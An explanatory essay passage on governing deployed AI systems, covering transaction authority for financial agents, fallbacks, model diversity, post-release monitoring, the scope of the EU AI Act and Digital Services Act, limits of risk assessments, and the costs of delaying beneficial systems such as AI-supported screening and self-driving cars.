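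A switch for AI programs also works only if someone knows which orders come from them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority. Firms still have some time to arrange this. In an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. This is similar to a gradual release, except that the firm expands what the system may do instead of how many people it reaches.

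### Fallbacks, varied models and monitoring

Stopping a faulty system can also cause harm if nothing else can do its work. A fallback reduces that harm, but it may not have enough capacity. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading by 44%. If a programme reduced its staff to match and then had to switch off the software, the remaining radiologists would have 79% more reading to do and might not be able to keep screening on schedule.

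Banks are considering fallbacks mainly because of cyberattacks. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) describes "bare metal" systems, which are completely independent of a bank's main technology and can take over if it fails. The Bank of England has also raised the idea of a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum level of service. A bank that had to withdraw a faulty payment or fraud-detection model would need something similar. Independence matters because a fallback can share the fault it is meant to protect against, as the old code on Knight's servers did.

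Using varied models reduces correlated errors, which the simple product for expected harm leaves out. Suppose a bank divides its customers equally among four models, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. Compared with using one such model for everyone, a fault in one of the four affects a quarter of the customers instead of all of them, but the chance of at least one fault rises from 1% to about 3.9%. The expected number of affected customers stays the same, while a failure that affects everyone becomes extremely unlikely. The protection disappears if all four models learned from the same flawed data.

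Monitoring a system after release helps people detect failures sooner. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that Bailey wants more testing of AI models before and after release, and better reporting and follow-up of incidents. Monitoring fails if it tracks only the software's own objective, as it would have with Starbucks' schedules, or if nobody has to act on the results, as with the error emails at Knight. A rule set in advance can help, such as one that suspends the software that checks English tests if it flags more than 20% of recordings.

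### How European law selects systems for scrutiny

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, assigns its "high-risk" duties mainly according to what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits is high-risk, whether or not it can do anything else. The Act exempts some systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into categories, but not if they profile people. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

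Developers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, make human oversight possible, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. If the system keeps learning, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

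The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess "systemic risks", including effects on elections, public health and children, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must then reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The experiment on X suggests that offering such a feed may do little for long-time users, because switching off the algorithmic feed had no measurable political effect on them.

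Each law can miss systems that the other would cover. A feed ranker is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, however many people it influences. A firm that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals falls outside the Digital Services Act because it has no platform. Neither law selects systems based on tight coupling or correlated errors, although EU financial rules cover some of the risks of automated trading. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, including the targeting and air-defence software that could contribute to the largest losses.

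### What an assessment can establish

An assessment under either law can't give a reliable figure for the worst failure, for the same reasons that testing can't. But an assessor can find out how many decisions a system makes, what it can do without approval, how long staff take to stop it in a drill and whether the fallback works. Suppose a bank's credit model decides 5,000 applications a day and staff check a sample once a week. If the check exposes the fault, the model can make at most 35,000 bad decisions before staff find it. The actual number would probably be much lower, since nearly all the decisions will probably be right, but the limit is still valid. Checking every day would reduce it to 5,000.

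This approach works less well for feeds, because nobody can set a maximum for the harm from a slightly angrier population. Experiments can show the direction of an effect, and sometimes its rough size over a few weeks. Platforms also write their own risk assessments and have a reason to understate the risks. Outside researchers can check these assessments only if they have data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

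### The cost of caution

Heavy precaution can keep systems that prevent harm out of use. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A country that screened 100,000 women without AI while waiting for more evidence might find about 140 fewer cancers at that screening, although some of them might never have caused harm. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If regulators had limited the cars to a tenth of that distance and people had driven the rest, there would have been about 50 more serious crashes. The Next Web makes a similar point about trading agents, which firms adopt because they can trade faster and more cheaply than people.

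*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017), compares allowing self-driving cars onto US roads when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of its scenarios the earlier release saved more lives, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades. But regulators would first have to establish that the cars were 10% safer, which would take billions of miles of driving. Like crash rates, the model also gives little information about faults that disable a whole fleet.

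Delay can also cause harm in a gradual release. Suppose the new version in the earlier example prevents one serious injury per million users a day. Withholding it from 99 million people for three days would result in 297 preventable serious injuries. That delay is not justified if the only likely defect is a lost message, but it could be if the defect might itself injure people. Size limits, halts and fallbacks usually sacrifice less of the system's benefit on an ordinary day, because people can use the system with them in place. Where they can reliably contain the damage, there is less reason to delay the release.
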